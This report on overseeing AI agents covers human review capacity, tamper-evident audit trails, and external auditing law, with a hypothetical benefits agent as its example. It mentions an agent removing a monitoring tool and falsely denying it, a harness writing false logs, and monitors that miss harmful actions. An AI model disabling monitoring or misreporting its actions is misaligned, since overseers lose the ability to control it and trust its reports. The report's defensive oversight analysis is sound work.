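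Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act only requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias and does not directly regulate the bias itself. Awareness may change little, since Green reports studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A provider might satisfy the provision's wording by displaying an on-screen warning that has no effect on what caseworkers approve.

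Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider alone, although the bias depends partly on motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 does require that organisation to assign competent people to oversight. The awareness duty is also difficult to enforce, because a regulator trying to prove that bias affected a decision would need to know what the correct decision was, and people will often dispute that. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective human oversight.

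### How much the benefits agency can review

Suppose the benefits agent makes 400 requests a day and a caseworker needs four minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 26.7 hours, which would occupy between three and four full-time staff. If 1% of the requests are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, two errors a day still pass, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. Assuming they catch half is fairly generous. At the rate in the programming experiment, 2.4 errors a day would pass, and at the rate among Anthropic's testers, about 3.5. One person reviewing all 400 requests in a 7.5-hour day would have just over a minute for each.

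Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take two hours and 40 minutes. The number of errors that pass would then depend on how many of them fall within that tenth, and on how many of those the reviewers catch:

errors let through = total errors × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed group × share of those caught)

| What caseworkers review | Share of errors in the reviewed group | Share of those caught | Review time per day | Errors let through per day |
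|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 requests | 100% | 50% | 26.7 hours | 2.0 |
| A random tenth | 10% | 50% | 2.7 hours | 3.8 |
| The riskiest tenth | 70% | 50% | 2.7 hours | 2.6 |
| The riskiest tenth, at twice the time per request | 70% | 80% | 5.3 hours | 1.8 |

The 70% and 80% are illustrative. With these values, selective review lets through slightly fewer errors than full review and takes a fifth of the time. To match full review, caseworkers would need to catch about 71% of the errors in the riskiest tenth. If that tenth contained less than half of all errors, even perfect reviewers could not match full review.

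*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation of a person reviewing up to 125 actions by a coding agent to show how sending the reviewer fewer actions could improve safety. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best result was 42%, when the reviewer received 64% of the actions. This pattern follows from the reviewer's fatigue, which Turan assumed rather than measured in real people. The simulation also does not support reviewing only a tenth of the actions, because its risk scores were too poor to leave that many unreviewed.

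People may also disagree about which requests are risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The benefits agency would have to decide whether to rank requests by how likely they are to be wrong or by how much harm a mistake would do.

The claimant's suspension might well fall outside the riskiest tenth. If the agency's risk score relied on the same travel data as the agent, a missing return flight would look like good evidence and the score would be low. The agency should therefore also review a random sample of the other 360 requests. But if those contained the remaining 30% of errors, a sample of 20 a day would include an error only about once every three weeks, and the reviewer might miss it.

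### Ways to improve oversight

#### Review by exception

People can let an agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to active monitoring. The figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and some interruptions happened because the agent was slow. A programmer is also watching their own project, whereas a caseworker may see nothing unusual until a claimant complains.

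The agency could also have people review larger decisions. One expert who rejected the plan to treat a missing return flight as evidence of emigration might prevent hundreds of wrongful suspensions. The higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is encouraging, although users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so someone would still need to check its actions against the plan.

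#### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. This would let the agency measure how often its reviewers catch errors, which it otherwise could not know. The agency would have to ensure that the planted requests could not take effect, as in Anthropic's experiment.

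Feedback on missed errors may help as well. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second round. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

The measurements would be rough at first. A reviewer who catches half of all errors could easily catch as few as 6 or as many as 14 of 20 planted errors by chance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted errors, and managers might use the scores to punish staff. The agency can plant only errors it has thought of, and it had not thought of the missing airport.

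#### Time and authority to refuse

In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time was presumably spent repairing the code, so the difference does not show that a longer review would have found the other defects. Still, a caseworker with one minute per file has little chance of checking an address against payroll records.

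Reed and colleagues hold organisations responsible for training staff and organising work so that staff do not rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the agent's work. They also propose that reviewers regularly practise without AI and record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. For example, a caseworker would decide where the claimant lives before reading the agent's conclusion that she has emigrated. Green cites studies in which this kind of exercise improved decisions, but it takes longer and reviewers may dislike it. Reviewers with the authority to refuse a recommendation may still lack the knowledge to use that authority well, as the evidence on US judges shows.

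#### AI systems that screen for the human

A second AI model can check requests without becoming less accurate over time. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's screening model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse in longer sessions. The human testers blocked only six commands that it allowed. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar change at Cursor, another maker of programming tools, made for the same reason, which is that people stop reading repeated requests carefully.

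In an earlier test by Anthropic, the screening model missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Haryanto's design, described earlier, a second model could only add refusals to those made by exact rules. The screening model instead replaces a human approver, so its mistakes can let harmful actions through.

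A dangerous command is also easier to recognise than a wrongful suspension. The request to suspend the claimant's payment would look as ordinary to a screening model as to software that monitors for drift. Anthropic's screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the information that the agent's tools return, so that neither the agent nor a malicious document can influence it. A similar model at the benefits agency would never receive the travel record. Even if it did, it would have no data from the missing airport. The caseworker would not have that data either, so somebody would have to ask the claimant where she was.

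## Audit trails: what to record and how far a record can be trusted

Reviewers will miss some errors, so the benefits agency must also be able to find out afterwards what its system did. When the claimant writes that she never emigrated, someone has to establish why the system suspended her payment, who allowed it, and how many other people are in the same position. An audit trail is a record of actions and the authority for them that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the record should be chronological and tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. It also recommends including approvals and waivers, which organisations often leave in email threads.

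Engineers also keep debugging logs, but these are for finding and fixing faults, and engineers can usually edit or delete them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that the usual monitoring tools assume that one party both writes and reads the log. That is fine for repairs, but the log is little use in a dispute where the other side suspects that party of altering it.

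The trail may contain the agent's explanation of why the suspension happened, but that explanation may be wrong. An audit means examining the trail and reaching a conclusion, and an agency could have an excellent trail that nobody ever examines. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the audit itself from auditability, which makes an audit possible.

### What each entry must hold

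An entry for the claimant's suspension might contain the following details, which are invented:

| What the entry records | The claimant's suspension |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Benefits agent 3, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
| Authority | The official who set the goal, and the caseworker who approved this request, with the time |
| Rule | Rule on claimants who move abroad, version 7, which allows a suspension with approval |
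| Request | Suspend payment on this case because the travel data contain no return flight |
| Action | The exact command sent to the payment system |
| Result | Status changed from "in payment" to "suspended", with the time |

Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record the sources the agent consulted, with a fingerprint of each source's contents. This could be the most useful field for the claimant, because the agency could use it to list every suspension that relied on a missing return flight.

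An audit trail needs to identify an agent by its instructions, data and tools as well as its model. A commentary in Solicitors Journal notes that changing an agent's instructions, data or tools can alter the legal and operational risk even if the model stays the same. The agent also needs an account that nobody else uses. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log contains only three. If staff share the account, the server's record cannot establish whether the agent or a person sent the unlogged email.

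Each sub-agent needs its own identifier, and its log entries have to identify the agent that started it. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's request for sensitive data but omits the agent that delegated the task. An investigator would find the agent that made the request but miss the one that prompted it.

The entry must name the version of the rule because rules for agents are often written as informal instructions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when an organisation's rules move into prompts with no owner, version history or record of testing. If someone at the agency added "treat a missing return flight as emigration" to the agent's instructions in June and reworded it in September, an auditor would need to know which wording applied in August.

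Requests and actions need separate fields. A log of only completed actions would omit every attempt that the enforcement layer refused. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Without the first attempt in the record, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around a rule.

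Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If entries omitted the time of approval, a log of ten million entries could not show whether caseworkers approved suspensions before they took effect.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same fingerprint, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

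In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose a trainee approves the claimant's suspension without the power to do so, and an official later changes the entry to name a senior caseworker. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

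| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the travel record | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent requests a suspension | b940 | b940 |
| 3. Trainee approves (changed to "senior caseworker") | 2fd8 | e61a |
| 4. Payment system suspends the payment | 90b3 | 4d77 |

If the official changes only the text of entry 3, the new text no longer matches the stored fingerprint, 2fd8. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that recomputes a chain from the beginning and reports the first break. If the official also replaces 2fd8 with e61a, the break moves to entry 4, whose fingerprint was computed from the old value.

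An official who can write to the whole log can also quickly recompute entry 4 and every entry after it, and the new chain passes the check. Only someone outside the agency who received 90b3 before the change would notice that the log now ends in 4d77. The same applies to deletion, because a chain without its last hundred entries is still valid. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts it, a log kept within the operator's own domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

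The agency should therefore deposit its latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. An intruder can still rewrite anything entered after the last deposit, so a longer interval exposes more entries. If the agency made one deposit each midnight, someone who broke in at six in the evening could alter 18 hours of entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. If they have, a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. The benefits agency already has auditors, so it probably does not need a blockchain.

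Time, storage and money are not much of an obstacle in either case. In tests on simulated workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, and depositing fingerprints for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. At 400 requests a day, the benefits agent would make 100,000 requests in a year of 250 working days. With one entry per request, the year's trail would take up about 51 megabytes. Several entries per request would still require little time, storage or money.

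### Proving that one entry is in the log

The claimant's adviser may want to check that the entry the agency has shown her is in the log. With a simple hash chain, the agency would have to supply every later entry too, including those about other people, but with a Merkle tree it would not.

To build a Merkle tree, software computes a fingerprint for each entry. It then computes a new fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, which halves the number, and repeats this until only one, the root, is left. A million entries take 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The agency deposits the root with an outsider.

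To prove that the claimant's entry is in the log, the agency gives her adviser the entry and 20 fingerprints, one from each round. The adviser computes the entry's fingerprint, combines it with the first of the 20, combines the result with the second, and so on. If the final result matches the deposited root, the entry was in the log when the agency made the deposit. The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a log twice as long would need only one more.

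Logging with Merkle trees is well established. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose Merkle trees record billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

### What an intact record does not prove

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect log entries after they are written, but cannot show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

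In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false when written. They added a hash chain to a programming agent's log and then made the agent's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

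Records can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it. When the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, but the saved records looked orderly.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. The people, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had chosen alterations that were hard to spot, so cruder ones would presumably be easier to find.

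Zhao proves that no amount of skill can overcome this. Suppose that on one day the agent suspends three payments, each with approval, and logs all three. On another day it suspends the same three with approval and a fourth without it, but leaves the fourth out of the log. The two logs are identical. Anyone who has only the log must reach the same conclusion about both days, so they can never safely conclude that a caseworker approved every suspension. A hash chain doesn't help, because it would also be the same for both days.

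Even a complete log would not establish whether the system's data matched the facts. The log in the claimant's case could contain every step, unaltered, and correctly note that the travel data showed no return flight, even though she was at home.

### Keeping a second record

The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes. Dai and colleagues logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every process the harness started. They compared this log with the harness's own. Anything found only in their log had been omitted from the harness's, and anything found only in the harness's had been fabricated or changed.

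The comparison worked much better than reading. In a test where the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It exposed all 11 cases in which the harness also gave the model false information, reporting that a failed software test had passed. The traffic with the model then contained the false report, but the record of processes showed that the test had failed. Dai and colleagues found no second record of this kind in any of the 16 agent frameworks they examined.

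These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes. An attacker who knew the rules found a gap by reusing genuine sentences from the record, and the researchers then closed it. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest, since a team that administers both records can alter both.

At the benefits agency, the payment system is the natural place for a second record. The agent can suspend payments only through that system, so a list kept there would include every suspension, even any missing from the agent's log. If the payment system listed 51 suspensions in a day and the agent's log listed 50, the agency would know that one entry was missing and which case it concerned. An entry that appeared only in the agent's log would mean that the agent had reported a suspension it never made.

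Other organisations hold useful records too. The firm that prints the agency's letters knows whether it received a letter that the agent logged as sent, and the claimant's bank knows when her payments stopped. The company that supplies the model may keep copies of every exchange with it. These copies are better evidence than anything on the agency's own servers, because the agency could not have altered them. Dai and colleagues retrieved their supplier's copies of 708 exchanges, and each matched their own record exactly.

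### Testing a claim against the records

Zhao proposes a way to use such records to check what an organisation says about its agents. In Zhao's example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the records, the firm and its auditor must agree on the exact policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The benefits agency might claim that an authorised caseworker approved every suspension in March before it took effect. An auditor would settle this by comparing the payment system's list of suspensions with a separate list of approvals.

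The auditor can reach three verdicts. The records support the claim if they cover every suspension and each has an approval. They contradict it if the list of approvals is complete and at least one suspension has no approval. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's example, the firm loses an hour of approval records when it moves its storage. An email from that hour has no surviving approval, but it would be wrong to report a violation, because the approval may have existed. The auditor reports the lost records as a separate failing.

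Zhao's case is a teaching example, and nobody has tested the method in practice. But the method is based on long-established rules of financial auditing, where an auditor checks that recorded transactions happened and that all transactions were recorded.

The agency could have avoided its original mistake by treating travel data in the same way. A missing return flight is evidence of emigration only if the data would have shown any return flight. The agency did not receive records from one airport, so the correct verdict on whether the claimant had returned was "undecidable", but the agent took the missing record to mean that she had emigrated.

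### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of what happened is weak evidence, though it is quick to get and can point an investigator in the right direction. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, can also leave out what led to its answer.

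An agent's account can mislead even when the agent is not being deceptive. If an auditor asks why it suspended a payment, the model generates new text, usually from the same record the auditor already has, so the answer adds no independent evidence. As commentary in Solicitors Journal notes, putting a system's explanation in an audit log does not make it independent evidence either.

Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Khan and colleagues would record an agent's goals, plans and confidence scores, so that people can notice when it departs from its task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because, they argue, its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it. A note that the benefits agency's agent inferred emigration from a missing flight would save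 an investigator a lot of time. The agency could keep the note in a separate field marked as the agent's statement.

The label matters because readers easily confuse what an agent reported with what another source confirmed. Dai and colleagues asked the AI models reading their records to estimate what share of the evidence the models cited had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overestimated it by 18 to 55 percentage points.

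### The Horizon case

The Post Office scandal in the UK shows what can happen when an institution trusts its records over the people who dispute them. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, usually a self-employed person who ran the branch under contract. Many subpostmasters said the software was wrong, but courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data.

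In Bates v Post Office, a civil case brought by subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not an AI agent, but its records had both weaknesses described above. A hash chain with its latest fingerprint held outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could have exposed changes to old entries. It would not have revealed a shortfall that was already false when the software recorded it, or a new transaction that Fujitsu staff added to a branch's accounts, which would have been chained like any other entry. Matching Horizon's figures against records from banks and other counterparties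 could have exposed some of the false shortfalls.

The law made matters worse because courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The subpostmasters had little access to such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about known faults. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

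A better audit trail could put the benefits claimant in a similar position. An official comparing a sealed, timestamped record with her letter saying she was at home may find the record more convincing, even though the seal doesn't show where she was. Her boarding pass or her employer's payroll record would be more relevant, and it comes from outside the system. The agency should treat such evidence as a reason to test the record, and give her the entries she needs to challenge it.

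### Privacy

A trail detailed enough to clear the claimant would also hold her travel history, address and finances, along with those of everyone else whose file the agent opened. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes a paradox in which the logging that makes an agent accountable can itself become surveillance. It concludes that engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict, because someone has to judge how much privacy to give up for how much accountability.

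A log can be designed to limit what each reader sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry separately and build the hash chain from fingerprints and a few basic details, such as the time and the tool used. An auditor investigating three suspensions out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those three entries. This protection depends on the agency handing over individual keys. If a court orders it to surrender the key it uses to derive a whole batch of keys, the recipient can read every entry in that batch.

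*aiAuthZ* can permanently delete personal details from a log whose chain reveals every change. It erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check. The log still shows that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was.

Once the evidence is deleted, nobody can reconstruct the case. If the agency erased the travel record after a year and the claimant learned of the mistake after two, the trail would show that the agency had suspended her payment, but not why. The agency could keep the evidence behind each suspension until the time for any challenge has passed, and delete routine look-ups that led to no action much sooner. This rule would still need an exception for faults that come to light years later, as Horizon's did.

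### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by both the provider, once the system is on the market, and the organisation that uses it.

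Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, sets the same minimum for deployers, the Act's term for organisations such as the benefits agency. Both articles refer specifically to data protection law, which may change how long an organisation can keep personal information.

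These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including some decisions about public benefits. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

The Act is much less specific than the table of entries above. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and not for a benefits system. A biometric log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. None of the three articles mentions tamper-evidence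 or a second record. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

The six-month minimum could also be too short for the claimant. Some DWP suspensions lasted for months, so an agency that kept logs for only six months might delete hers before she had an answer. It would struggle to justify that period as appropriate to a system that stops people's income. The words "under their control" leave another gap. If the contractor runs the system and holds the logs, the agency's duty under Article 26 may cover very little. Article 19 requires the contractor to keep the logs, but does not itself entitle the agency to a copy. The agency would need to secure access in its contract before it starts using the system.

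## External auditors: independence, access and power

A complete, tamper-evident log will not help the benefits claimant much if only the agency and its contractor read it. An external auditor, who does not answer to the organisation under review, can examine the log on behalf of people who have no access to it. To be external in more than name, an audit must meet three conditions. The auditor must not depend on the organisation for money, future work or continued access. The auditor must also see enough to judge whether the organisation's claims are true. Finally, somebody must be obliged to act on the findings, even if the auditor cannot punish anyone.

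The UK's National Audit Office, which examines government departments, comes close to having full independence, access and power. Parliament approves its budget, the law entitles it to departments' documents, and a parliamentary committee questions officials about its reports. AI developers have mostly faced weaker scrutiny. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded that full audits of the companies with the most capable general-purpose models did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

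### Weaker kinds of review

Internal reviewers may see everything, but they work for the organisation they review. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow a review or approve a product early to meet a launch date. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work.

Certification checks a product against a fixed standard, usually once. This works better for a kettle than for an agent, because an agent's behaviour depends on instructions, filters and tools that someone can change at any time after certification.

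Outside experts also test models at a developer's invitation. Government institutes in the UK and US have found problems this way that developers fixed before release. But the developer chooses the testers and can influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. A tester who publishes an unwelcome result may not be invited back. In 2025, most outside testers had only the access an ordinary customer has.

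### Proposed levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to trust the company. The third column below applies them to deployed agents.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude about agents | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | The versions tested did not show a particular dangerous behaviour | The company may use another version, or give its agents more tools |
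| Moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | The model tested is the one in use, and the company followed its release procedure in the cases examined | Systems outside the sample, including undisclosed ones, may be unsafe |
| High | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | No major deployment or change has gone unnoticed, even among agents the company uses internally | Someone may have compromised the monitoring itself |
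| Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The same conclusions hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Someone may have found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible.

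The levels apply to whole companies because a favourable result for one system can mislead people about the rest. A company may have a well-controlled public product while its own staff use an agent with far more permissions. Safe parts can also form an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out a long harmful task if software splits it into harmless-looking steps.

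All four assurance levels concern developers. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other companies' models, and expect separate assessments to cover particular uses. Even very high assurance about the developer would not reveal that the benefits agency lacked one airport's records, so the agency and its contractor would need their own audit.

### What financial auditing teaches

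Companies pay the accountants who audit them, so an auditor who upsets a client may lose next year's fee. Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their own auditors but barred those auditors from selling them many other services. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, required the lead partner to change every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

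Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in the Philippines turned out to be missing. EY had approved its financial statements for years. The two banks supposedly holding the money said that documents about the bank accounts were false. A client's documents need confirmation from someone other than the client, just as an AI agent's own log needs confirmation from a source other than the agent.

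Brundage and colleagues also see these failures as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could be in a worse position because there are so few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five. A firm that earned equal fees from all five and had no other income would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left.

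Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies that could reduce this dependence. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. From the high level upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. A body modelled on the board that Sarbanes–Oxley created would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

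Governments could instead conduct the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, this could be faster than building a private audit industry, and more independent. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to retain experts. They also do not want one institution to control all oversight. Government institutes' pre-release tests have already found problems, which suggests that states can recruit capable testers, but auditing whole companies every year is a much larger job.

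### What a sample can miss

An auditor usually cannot read every action an agent has taken, and so examines a sample. The chance that the sample reveals no breach at all is:

chance of finding none = (1 − breach rate × share of breaches recognised)^(number of actions sampled)

If one action in a thousand breaks a rule and reviewers recognise every breach they see, an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen actions would find three breaches on average. The chance that it would find none is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At 100,000 requests a year, the benefits agent could commit 100 breaches and still get a clean report.

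| Breaches | How the auditor samples | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, all recognisable | 3,000 random actions | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000, half recognised | 3,000 random actions | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000, all recognisable | 3,000 random actions | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000, all recognisable | 3,000 random actions | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000, all on one day | 8 whole days out of 250 | 97% |

Rare breaches are harder to find by sampling because the sample has to grow as the rate falls. If the benefits agent committed one serious breach in 100,000 actions, the auditor would have to read 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

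Clustering of breaches makes no difference if the auditor picks each action at random from the whole year. But some breaches consist of a sequence of actions, so auditors have good reason to read actions in blocks. Suppose a faulty update causes all 100 breaches on a single day. An auditor who reads eight whole days, or 3,200 actions, has only a 3.2% chance of choosing that day. If the same breaches were spread randomly over the year, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

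Disguised breaches require an even larger sample. If reviewers recognise half of the breaches, which was a fairly generous assumption for caseworkers, the auditor needs about 6,000 actions to bring the risk back to 5%. If they recognise none, as could happen with suspensions like the claimant's, no sample is large enough. The auditor also cannot sample actions that are missing from the log.

Sampling is therefore best kept for questions that need human judgement. Software can check every suspension for a valid approval and list the suspensions that relied on a missing return flight. The auditor could then investigate some of the listed cases with evidence from outside the agency, take extra samples after each update, and still draw some actions at random to find unexpected problems.

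### New laws in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must hire an auditor every year.

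The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departures from the Act's requirements.

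These access rights are strong, but the provisions on independence are weaker than those in financial auditing. The Act does not require developers to rotate auditors, and it sets no waiting period before audit staff can join a developer they have audited. The developer also decides what to redact before it publishes the report and sends it to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if repeated.

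The audit covers a narrow range of harm. It checks compliance with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also manage such risks from their own use of models, including models that get around oversight. Wrongful benefit suspensions would almost certainly fall outside the audit.

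Two California bills became law on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided payment does not depend on the result. The state must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misrepresenting their findings.

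Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029, and the public will be able to report misconduct (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that audit requirements were likely to follow.

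### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

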